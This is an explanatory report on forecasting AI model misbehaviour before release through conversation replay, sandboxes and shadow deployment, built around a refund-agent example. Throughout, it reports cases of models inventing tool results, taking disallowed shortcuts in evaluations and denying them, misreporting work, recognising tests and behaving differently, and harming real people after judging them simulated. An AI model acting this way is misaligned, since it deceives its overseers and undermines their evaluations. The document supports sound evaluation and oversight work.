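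An automated grader then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search. The team used the share of new replies with each fault to forecast its rate after release. To check the forecasts, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

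For GPT-5.4, the team registered their forecasts and scoring method on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team first looked at the real rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

Replay predicted the direction of large changes well, getting 12 of 13 right across the three releases. A change counted as large if the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and that OpenAI uses in its published safety reports, got 7 of the 13 right. Three of its six misses concerned extremist content, where its prompts produced no failures in any version and so could not predict a change. With small changes included,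 replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The forecasts of actual rates were also fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast is 15 per 100,000, the actual rate might be 10. But some errors were much larger, as in these results for GPT-5.4.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
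|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast from replay was a sharp fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, which was 21 times the forecast rate.

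Overall, replay did not beat the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would do better. Their test gave a p-value of 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to replay would occur about two times in three.

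They point out that replay did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and did worse mainly where rates changed little. This is somewhat reassuring, because developers most need to know about large changes. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, so developers can't trust replay only for the behaviours whose rates do.

Replay forecast the rates better than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories. The result was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the team does not treat it as confirmed because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The original forecasts of 6 March, the only ones available before release, were not clearly better than either alternative.

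Replay can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search through the replayed conversations would have found it before release. This was the only new kind of misbehaviour OpenAI knows of in those four models' ChatGPT conversations, and it was fairly common, so finding it is only weak evidence that the search would find something rarer.

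### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real one, or because the inputs have changed since the developers recorded them. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. The inputs were then right, so any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the environment. The original replay had used GPT-5.2's conversations, so the difference between the two replays showed the effect of the inputs.

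Suppose the refund company forecasts 40 wrong refunds per 10,000 conversations, and the real rate after release is 60. It then replays the candidate on the new conversations and gets 48. The inputs account for a factor of 48 / 40 = 1.2, and the environment for 60 / 48 = 1.25. Multiplied together, they give the full error of 1.5. The two factors can also offset each other, so that a forecast is right by luck.

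OpenAI's largest errors came mostly from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated replies in the replay and the software in ChatGPT. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search today doesn't return what it returned last month. For coding agents, OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses.

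Before a release, developers can measure how much of the error comes from the environment by replaying the incumbent on its own records and checking whether it misbehaves as often as it did in deployment. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar faults. Some of the errors in the second group were too large to be due to chance. If the refund company's incumbent makes wrong refunds in 0.50% of real conversations but 0.30% of replayed ones, the company should fix its replay before using it to judge the candidate.

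A developer should also keep the replay software unchanged until it has checked the forecasts. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but then changed its software so much that it could not fairly compare the forecasts with the real rates.

### Choosing the time window

The age of the records matters too. Williams and colleagues used conversations from a long period, hoping to even out seasonal changes. For GPT-5.2 that period ran from 11 December to 31 January, while they measured GPT-5.4's real rates from 12 to 26 March. They later concluded that more recent records might have worked better.

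Their reason was that rates change even when the model stays the same. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. For the behaviours that varied most, the change of model made the bigger difference. Some of the variation during a model's time in service may come from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt rather than from changes in users.

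This variation distorts forecasts more than comparisons. If the incumbent's rate of wrong refunds moves between 0.4% and 0.6% from week to week, a replay of one week's records may give a poor estimate of either version's rate next month. But both versions process the same records, so the company can still see which did better that week.

A sensible plan is to use the last two or three weeks for the main comparison and to run older periods separately. The refund company might find that the candidate makes wrong refunds in 0.38% of recent conversations but 0.70% of those from early January, when people return Christmas presents. If it had pooled a whole year of conversations, the higher January rate would have barely changed the average.

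### Whether models recognise the test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI notes that such detection has already affected the results of some alignment tests, which check whether models act as their developers intend. Replay should reduce this problem because its inputs come from real users.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to say whether each of a large set of conversations was real use or a test. It labelled replayed ChatGPT conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% versus 5.4%). Across six groups of conventional tests, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

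The results were similar for the model's reasoning during the task, where it mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, compared with 26.8% in a set of tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals).

Newer models working as coding agents notice more often that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which a mix of models had done. Simulated tools may have made some of the replays recognizable as tests.

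Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in this replay, and Sol received 73. To check whether awareness of being tested explained the improvement, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed signs of it, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This supports the comparison between the models more than it supports the measured rate of misbehaviour. If awareness were spread evenly over tasks, it could hide at most about a tenth of Astra's failures. But a model may be most suspicious in the situations that tempt it to misbehave, in which case the roughly 5,200 tasks where Astra suspected a test could conceal as many failures as OpenAI found in all the others. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

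### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's records. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to let their conversations be published in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with real rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT.

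Replaying the old WildChat conversations brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although no model had that habit when the conversations took place. In Williams and colleagues' version of the test, on three models, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent records. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

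However, the forecasts can be far off. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which would leave an auditor unsure whether a fault occurs once in 1,000 replies or once in 10,000. The method did worst on the six behaviours most connected with agents, such as misreporting completed work, where errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two-thirds of the replayed conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. An auditor can learn little from such records about an agent that works through dozens of steps.

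Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which makes dishonesty harder to judge. In Williams and colleagues' test, the average error for dishonest behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 without that reasoning, though the difference could be due to chance.

Public records do allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the resulting ranking was almost the same as Petri's. Petri tests for serious misconduct and WildChat is mostly everyday chat, so both rankings may reflect general quality. GPT-5.4 may also favour models from its own company.

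### Rare failures

A replay that finds no failures only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If each conversation fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 100,000 clean replays the bound is about 3 per 100,000. At 100,000 conversations a day, the refund company could still have about three such failures every day.

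Replay can easily miss rare failures. By the same formula, a failure that occurs once in 200,000 conversations has a chance of (1 − 1/200,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%, of never appearing in 100,000 replays. Yet in service it would happen every other day on average. The company would need about 600,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its own method at about one in 200,000 messages.

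| Replays without a failure | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of missing a one-in-200,000 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 15 per 100,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 3 per 100,000 | 61% |
| 600,000 | 0.5 per 100,000 | 5% |

These figures assume that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half, the upper bound after 100,000 clean replays doubles to 6 per 100,000. A grader that wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000 will produce about ten false flags in 100,000 replays, so people have to read every flagged case to count the real failures among them.

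The replayed conversations must also differ from one another. Running 1,000 records 100 times each shows how much the candidate's answers vary, but it covers only 1,000 situations. If no customer in those records tried to claim the same refund twice, more repeats will not show how the candidate handles such a claim.

Faults that nobody has described in advance are even harder to rule out. When Williams and colleagues searched 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed that they could be sure of noticing a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, they could rule out only new faults more common than about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations. For a single known fault with no cases in the same sample, the bound would be about 0.4 per 100,000.

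Developers who know where a failure is likely can replay more of those cases. Suppose 1% of the refund company's conversations concern claims over $500. A random sample of 100,000 conversations contains only about 1,000 of these. If the company instead replays 50,000 large claims and finds no serious error, the upper bound is 6 per 100,000 large claims, or 0.06 per 100,000 conversations overall. That is 50 times tighter than the bound from a random sample of 100,000. Any rate for the whole service must weight each kind of conversation by its real share. Collecting 50,000 large claims would take 50 days, though, so the company can get this precision only by using older records. Targeted replay also does not help find failures in kinds of conversation the company did not think to check.

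### Conditions missing from the records

A replay can only test the candidate on conditions that have already occurred. Running several periods separately can show how sensitive the candidate is to particular conditions, such as the January returns or a week when the payment service was slow. Steady results across a whole year show that the candidate copes with what happened in that year, but the records may not include a new payment method, a new kind of fraud or a change in consumer law.

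When developers know about a change in advance, they can edit the records to match. If the refund company is about to cut its return period from 60 days to 30, it can put the new rule into the candidate's instructions. It must also update the grader, or the grader will mark correct refusals of late requests as errors. But the customers in the records still write as people who expect 60 days. After the change, some customers will argue that nobody told them, or say that the parcel arrived late, and the edited records won't contain those conversations.

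New abilities cause a similar problem. Suppose the candidate, unlike the incumbent, can offer store credit. Few customers in the old conversations ask for it, because it wasn't available, so replay will barely test how the candidate handles those requests. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method works when a model gains substantially new abilities. The people in the records also can't react to the candidate.

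Developers can at least partly control how old the records are when they release a new version. OpenAI described its replay estimates for GPT-5.5 as reflecting a particular point in time, because both the conversations and its software change. If later stages take two months, the refund company can repeat the replay on the latest week's conversations before it releases the candidate. If the incumbent's results have shifted since the first replay, the inputs have changed, and the company should find out how before continuing.

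## Letting the new version act in a sandbox

Replay tests single steps, but in a sandbox the candidate carries out a whole task. It must continue from each response the environment returns, including responses caused by its own mistakes.

Suppose the refund agent needs eight steps to settle a claim and gets each one right 99% of the time. If it never recovers from a mistake, it settles about 92% of claims correctly (0.99⁸). If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, the figure rises to about 96%. Replay can measure the 99% per-step accuracy, but it reveals little about recovery because the records contain only the incumbent's mistakes.

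The company could also observe recovery by running the candidate on its live systems. But Williams and colleagues point out that the harms developers want to forecast, such as leaked data or damaging changes, could then happen during the test.

### Building the sandbox

The company first copies the agent's whole configuration, along with the order database, rules index and payment software it works with. The copy must be isolated from the originals, so engineers block outgoing network connections, restrict the candidate to passwords that work only inside the copy, and disconnect the copied payment software from the bank so that it records transfers without making them.

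The company then sets up test accounts for customers whose histories it knows completely. One customer bought headphones for $80 and asks for a refund on day 45. Another asks for a second refund on the same order. Real histories with the names and card numbers changed work better than invented ones, which tend to be too tidy. Because the company knows each history, it can write down the right outcome before the candidate begins.

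Some tools can run as real software on the copied data. Others, such as a courier's tracking service, belong to outside firms, so the company has to imitate them with fixed rules or with a language model that writes plausible responses. Another language model can play the customer, with instructions such as "you have lost the receipt, you are annoyed, and you would accept store credit". This model should not see the agent's prompt or the scoring rules, or it may steer the conversation toward the expected answer.

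Engineers then inject faults, such as a payment service that confirms after thirty seconds instead of one, an order database that returns yesterday's data, or a customer who sends the same message twice. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a sandbox where everything works would hide some of the worst behaviour. Injecting a fault into every run also produces evidence about rare conditions quickly. The gate sheet allows no duplicate payments. If the candidate makes none in 3,000 runs with a slow payment service, the 95% upper bound on the duplicate rate is one in 1,000 such conversations. If the service is slow in 1% of real conversations, a rate at that bound would still mean one duplicate payment a day.

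After each run, the company restores everything, including the agent's memory. Otherwise a refund from one run would appear in the customer's file in the next. To test memory, for example with a customer who comes back the following day, the company needs to keep the state for the whole series of visits. The incumbent and the candidate should start from the same saved state and face the same faults at the same times, so that chance affects both equally.

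Scoring has to cover the final state of the systems as well as the agent's messages. An agent can write "I have refunded your $80" without calling the payment tool, or refuse a refund it has already paid. A short program can compare the payment records with the outcome the company wrote down and check that nobody else's order has changed.

An agent can reach the correct final state in the wrong way. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that all five leading models it tested took shortcuts the task did not allow, which can make a model look more capable than it is, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When AISI asked the models about the shortcuts, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. The refund company should therefore inspect the log of actions instead of asking the agent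 what it did. For example, if someone left the expected outcome in a field of the test account and the candidate read it, the log would show that.

### Making simulated tools realistic

Coding agents are hard to test with simulated tools because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services outside the conversation. Rebuilding these files and services exactly is often impractical, so Williams and colleagues had a language model write the tools' responses. They tested the method on about 120,000 trajectories, or records of an agent's steps, from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. They drew these at random from the work for which they had the full state of the code.

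They gave the simulator four aids, each of which has an equivalent for the refund company.

| Aid | How it helps the simulator | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| The original trajectory | An identical call gets the identical result, a similar call gets a plausible variation, and past connection failures can recur | The incumbent's conversation, with its tool results |
| The code as it stood at the time | The simulator can run many commands on a copy and return the true result | The orders and refund rules as they stood that day |
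| A searchable database of past tool calls and responses | It shows what each tool's responses usually look like | Past responses from the courier's tracking service |
| Read-only access to network services | It indicates what a call would probably have returned | Access to the product catalogue, without permission to edit it |

To measure realism, the team showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four. Random guessing would produce 50%. Every aid the team tested separately helped, and the benefits added up. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own work with simulated tools, it also misbehaved about as often as it had in reality.

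This is good evidence that a simulator can imitate a computer convincingly, at least over a single turn. However, the team had tuned the simulator's instructions against this kind of judge over eight rounds, strengthening the judge as they went. A different judge might detect signs that this one missed. The original trajectory is also less useful when the candidate takes a very different path from the incumbent, which is when developers most need a sandbox.

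### Simulating people

Simulated people are harder to trust than simulated computers. A program usually returns the same result when given the same command and files, so a good copy is enough. But a customer's next message depends on patience, money, what a friend said and many other things that no record contains.

The 49.5% result applies only to tools. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that simulating a single reply may miss how users and models adapt to each other over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. This suggests that developers should not expect accurate error rates from simulated users. The refund company still needs simulated users because they are its only way to take the candidate through all eight steps without involving real customers.

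The company can check its simulated customers by running the incumbent against them and comparing the results with the incumbent's real conversations. Suppose 20% of real customers argue after a refusal, but only 5% of simulated ones do. The company can instruct more simulated customers to argue, then check the new rate against real conversations that it did not use for the adjustment. Staff can also play difficult customers, using the transcripts of past frauds as scripts. But these methods all rely on how people treat the incumbent, and people may treat the candidate differently.

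### When the world reacts to the new version

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, analyse how such deployment response can turn an apparent improvement into a loss. Let J(x; W) be the average score of version x in world W, and let W(x) be the world that results when x is in service. At the direct level, the world stays as it was under the incumbent:

direct gain = J(new; W(old)) − J(old; W(old)).

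This is the improvement before the world reacts. At the actor level, the environment responds to the candidate:

actor gain = J(new; W(new)) − J(old; W(old)).

The two differ by J(new; W(new)) − J(new; W(old)), the change in the candidate's score that its own release causes. At the strategic level, other people or AI agents also adapt their behaviour. If R(x) is how they behave after adapting to x, then

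strategic gain = J(new; R(new)) − J(old; R(old)),

where the scores also include the environment's response.

For the refund company, the score is the share of conversations without a wrong refund. The incumbent scores 99.50%. The candidate would score 99.60% if nothing else changed, a direct gain of 0.10 percentage points. But it consults payment records more often, which slows the payment service and causes some duplicate refunds. Its score falls to 99.57%, so the actor gain is 0.07 points. Then customers discover that it grants a refund whenever they mention a lawyer. The score falls to 99.30%, so the strategic gain is −0.20 points. The direct gain is 100 fewer wrong refunds a day, so 100 successful uses of the trick each day would cancel it.

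Sandbox errors are most likely to hide or reverse small gains. If each version's sandbox score is within e of the score it would get in service, the measured difference between two versions can be wrong by as much as 2e. To be sure of the direction of a real gain of 0.10 points, the company would need a sandbox accurate to within 0.05 points for both versions.

A test of a self-editing agent's changes must be accurate on the changes that the agent proposes, which may be concentrated where the test is weakest. High average accuracy does not ensure this, as Wang and colleagues prove with a hypothetical test that scores every version correctly except two neighbours, whose scores it swaps. With 100 versions whose true scores are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the average error is only about 0.0002. But if the agent keeps proposing to replace the better of those two versions with the worse one,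 the test approves a harmful change every time.

The experiments compared less demanding tests with more demanding ones that included the other players' responses to each update. They used Leduc and Kuhn poker, two simplified forms of the card game, and Melting Pot, a set of games for several AI agents. Each of the 90 cases offered a choice between keeping the current version and adopting one of a fixed set of updates. In 51 cases, none of the options that the less demanding test ranked best was among the best once the other players had responded.

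A separate experiment in Leduc poker varied how long the opponents could adapt. Among updates that looked like improvements in the simpler test, 2.5% made the player worse off when opponents had one step to respond, and 51.7% did when they had eight. The refund company could imitate this by running its sandbox in rounds, since a candidate that does well in the first round might do badly in the eighth. After each round, the simulated customers would learn which messages had led to refunds and use them more often.

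Such tests are expensive, so Wang and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing which updates to test. It favours the test most likely to change the final choice, relative to its cost. If two candidates are nearly tied and a third is far behind, the company would spend its budget on the close pair. In a driving simulation with eight possible updates and enough budget to test four, the final choice fell short of the best one by an average of 0.0055 under the rule, compared with 0.0435 when the updates to test were chosen at random. The advantage was very small in Kuhn poker and uncertain in Melting Pot.

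All of these results come from simulations. They show that reactions can reverse an improvement, but the 51.7% figure doesn't estimate how often that happens to commercial agents. Poker opponents gain directly from exploiting a player's weaknesses, while most customers of a refund agent only want their money back. Fraudsters, who do gain from exploiting the agent, are probably the closest match to poker opponents.

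### When the model recognises the sandbox

A sandbox usually gives a model more clues that it is being tested than replayed conversations do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

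Models that recognise a test do not always behave better in it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models heeded warnings in a test and in similar situations in real Codex use. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Yet all six heeded warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

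Hsu and Arnesen's suggested explanation is that the models guessed what the test was for, often wrongly. Models that correctly inferred they should heed the warning did so 61.3% of the time, while those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions heeded it only 22.8% of the time. The test and real cases were only roughly matched, and six models are a small sample, but the result means developers cannot simply assume a sandbox score is too high and adjust it downward.

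One response is to make the sandbox more realistic. The refund company can remove customers called Test User, prices that are all round numbers and tool responses that contradict each other. But according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that an environment that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Anthropic is also working on more realistic tests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company acknowledges its methods for measuring test recognition are imperfect, so models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

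Another response is to measure how much recognising a test changes behaviour. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal states, and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. This figure doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, an omission that cheema (2026) criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The refund company could run the same scenarios twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible. If the wrong-refund rate is 0.3% with the signs and 0.5% without them, the signs make the candidate look safer than it is. If the rates are equal, the company has some reassurance, although the candidate may have recognised both versions as tests.

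Isolation can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that a model's actions affected real people and organisations during an AISI test in which internet access was deliberately left on.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then studied that model in simulated versions of the same test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people its actions would affect were part of the simulation. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a sandbox as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If the refund company's candidate pays a fraudster "because this is only a test", it has still failed, since it might draw the same conclusion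 about a real customer.

### Two gates for a self-editing agent

An agent that edits its own instructions needs a sandbox that can run with little human help. In *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built one for OpsHarness, a harness that helps a general-purpose agent find the causes of faults in large computer systems. After each diagnosis, an engineer marks the answer right or wrong and supplies the true cause. OpsHarness uses these cases to propose edits to its own procedures, rules and tools.

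OpsHarness applies each proposed edit to a fresh copy of the harness, leaving the live one untouched. The inner gate tests the copy on the cases that prompted the edit. The copy must be at least as accurate as the live version, cost at most about 5% more to run, and improve on either accuracy or cost. The outer gate then tests the copy on other past cases, where it must again be at least as accurate and stay within the cost limit. The agent can revise an edit that fails, but OpsHarness discards it if it still fails after three rounds.

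Huang and colleagues ran the system with four models through 12 successive periods. By the last period, the full system identified the correct cause in 83% of cases on average, compared with 43% for a version that never edited itself. A version without the outer gate, which adopted any edit that helped with the cases that prompted it, reached only 33%. In one example, the agent had missed several network faults and began giving network problems more weight. This fixed the original cases, but the agent then attributed processor and memory faults to the network, although it had previously diagnosed them correctly. With both gates in place, OpsHarness rejected 37% of proposals.

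The gates are simpler than the two-gate rule of Cai and colleagues, and give weaker protection. The inner gate measures improvement on cases that the agent has already studied, and the outer gate does not account for chance. If an edit breaks 5% of cases and the outer gate tests 20 cases, the probability that none of the broken cases are in the sample is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The sandbox is easier to build than one for refunds, because diagnosing a fault mostly means reading recorded data, which do not change in response to the agent.

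Before each round of edits, OpsHarness draws a new sample for the outer gate, spread across fault types and dates. This brings in recent cases and prevents the agent from gradually fitting its edits to one fixed test. Huang and colleagues argue that if the computer system changes, the agent will at worst perform about as well as it did before it learned anything, and can then learn again. But that estimate comes from an agent with no learned rules. Outdated rules may be worse than none, as were the harmful edits in their experiment.

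Drawing new samples does not solve this problem if the right answers have changed. As in replay, the refund company would have to update the recorded answers first. Otherwise, if the company shortened its return period, the outer gate would reject an edit that applied the new limit.

### What if the refund policy changes?

Developers can use a sandbox to test a change before it happens, but only if they think to include that change. OpenAI similarly says that repeated tests cover only known risks and selected environments, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*.

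The refund company's candidate learned from conversations in which the limit was 60 days, so it may have memorized that number instead of learning to look up the rule. The company can test this by changing the policy inside the sandbox. The table counts days from the date of purchase.

| Policy in the sandbox | What the customer does | Correct final state | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
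| 60 days, as now | Asks on day 45 | One refund | The candidate cannot apply the present rule |
| 30 days | Asks on day 45 | No refund | It has learned the old limit by heart |
| 90 days | Asks on day 75 | One refund | It refuses late requests whatever the rule |
| 30 days, but only for new orders | Asks on day 45 about an order from before the change | One refund | It ignores the date on which the rule took effect |
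| 30 days in the rules index, 60 in the agent's memory | Asks on day 45 | No refund | It trusts its memory over the current rules |
| 60 days in the rules index, but the payment tool already enforces 30 | Asks on day 45 | No refund, and a colleague takes over | It tries to get around the tool's limit |
| 30 days from delivery | Says on day 45 that the parcel came last week, though the courier recorded delivery on day 3 | No refund | It believes the customer without checking |

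The company should repeat each test with different products, wordings and dates, especially dates just before and after the limit. Suppose that with a 30-day limit, the candidate still pays refunds requested after day 30 in 38 of 200 runs, or 19%. If requests between days 31 and 60 make up 2% of conversations, or 2,000 a day, the 30-day limit would add about 380 wrong refunds a day to the candidate's present total of 400. The company could still release the candidate under the 60-day policy, but before changing the policy it would need to retrain the agent or make the payment tool reject late refunds.

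Passing with limits of 30, 60 and 90 days would suggest that the candidate reads the rule, but would not show that it can handle a different kind of rule, such as a restocking fee that depends on the product's condition. The company can generate thousands of policies by varying the period, fees and required evidence, but people still choose what to vary, and a new form of fraud may depend on something they did not include.

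The sandbox also goes out of date. The courier updates its tracking service, customers start using a new payment method, and the company stops selling products that are still in the copied order database. Before each release, the company should rebuild the sandbox from its current systems, add recent frauds and complaints, and correct any tests whose answers have changed. The company can also check the sandbox by regularly running the incumbent in it. If the incumbent's wrong-refund rate stays at 0.5% in the sandbox but rises to 0.8% with real customers, the sandbox no longer resembles the real service.

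## Running the new version in shadow on live inputs

A sandbox gradually diverges from the service it copies. Shadow deployment avoids this by sending live customer messages to the new version while the current version keeps answering them.

### Copying the inputs

The refund company's engineers put a small program in front of the agent. When a customer writes in, the program passes the message to the incumbent and sends a copy to the candidate. Both copies carry the same identifier, so the company can later match the two decisions. The incumbent must never wait for the candidate, because the customer should not notice if the candidate is slow or crashes.

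Some systems don't compare versions on the same live inputs. *PEAR* (2026) describes a way of testing ranking changes in a commercial search engine. It compares versions request by request in replay, but in shadow each version gets its own group of copied live searches, so developers can compare only group averages. This makes small differences harder to detect, as with separate samples in replay. PEAR also uses the same model to score results at both stages, so if that model wrongly favours long product titles, for example, fresh searches won't correct the error.

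The two versions should also see the same data. Suppose the incumbent issues a refund, and two seconds later the slower candidate opens the customer's file, finds the refund, and does not issue another. The log shows a disagreement that arose only because the candidate ran second. To prevent this, the company can save whatever the incumbent reads and give the candidate the same results. If the candidate looks up something the incumbent did not, the result should come from a snapshot taken when the message arrived.

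Even read-only calls can do damage. If the courier allows 200,000 tracking lookups a day and the incumbent makes 120,000, a candidate that makes the same number will use up the quota and break the live service.

Copied traffic tests the serving software as well as the model. Wu and Xu use it to check their contracts under real batch sizes and prompt lengths, which a fixed set of test prompts does not reproduce. But a candidate that gets one message in ten may run in smaller batches than it would with full traffic, so the company should copy all its traffic for at least a few busy hours. Otherwise it will learn little about whether 95% of replies would arrive within ten seconds.

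### Holding back the writes

The candidate must be able to decide on a refund without paying it. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has a design that makes this fairly simple. Its users can set up agents that act when something happens in a project, such as a new bug report. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, one program records the changes an agent asks for. A second program, which has the necessary permissions, checks the changes and makes them. To hold back the changes, GitHub only has to stop the second program from making them.

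In GitHub's staged mode, the system skips every write and shows a preview instead, such as the text of a comment the agent would have posted (*Staged Mode*). Users can also preview one risky type of write and let the others go ahead. If users have programmed their own write action, however, GitHub only passes it a signal that staged mode is on, and the action's own code has to skip the write.

The refund company might have an old email tool that ignores such a signal and sends customers a second reply. Giving the shadow candidate read-only credentials is safer, because a forgotten tool will then fail instead of acting.

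The payment tool's reply affects what the candidate does next. In GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an agent gets an identifier confirming that its request was recorded, not that the change succeeded. If the refund agent's tool replies "recorded", the candidate may tell the customer that the refund is pending, which it would not write in service. If the tool replies "paid", the candidate may check the account, find no refund and try again. The company can solve this with a private ledger that shows the candidate its own refunds. The candidate also needs a private memory, because otherwise the incumbent might read in a shared note that a customer has had a refund when no money has moved.

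### Previewing a write and carrying it out

A preview tests an agent's decision but not the system that carries it out. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* describes how to give an agent more freedom in stages. The agent starts by only writing reports, then previews its changes. If necessary, it next makes real changes to a target outside the live project, before it works on the live project.

GitHub calls the step with real changes "shadow evaluation". The agent receives live events, as in shadow deployment, but writes to a disposable copy, as in a sandbox. The refund company could do the same by connecting the candidate to a copy of the payment system that has no link to the bank.

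| Fault | What a preview shows | What a real write to the copy shows |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate pays a claim that the rules do not allow | A refund that a reviewer can recognise as wrong | The same |
| It sends the number 80 to a system that counts in cents | "Refund 80", which looks right | A payment of $0.80 |
| A customer sends a claim twice and two copies of the agent handle it | Two sensible refunds, on different pages of the log | Two payments, unless the system rejects the second |
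| It lacks permission to refund gift cards | A sensible refund | An error message |

GitHub considers previews sufficient when the main risk is a poor decision. It recommends real writes when developers need to test permissions, duplicates or simultaneous actions, or to inspect the state the agent leaves behind. A company whose agent pays out money needs both previews and real writes, because all of these matter.

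It also advises developers to record each agent decision when it is made, because a later reconstruction from logs may be wrong. The refund company would store the message, the configuration identifier, the data that each version read and both decisions. If a safety rule cuts a proposed refund from $600 to $500, the company should store both amounts, as Bista recommends for network controllers. Otherwise the log would not show how often the candidate relies on the rule.

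GitHub also warns that not every later correction is evidence of the right answer. An employee who reverses a refund after reading the claim has judged it, unlike a program that marks all old claims as resolved every night.

### Why agreement is not correctness

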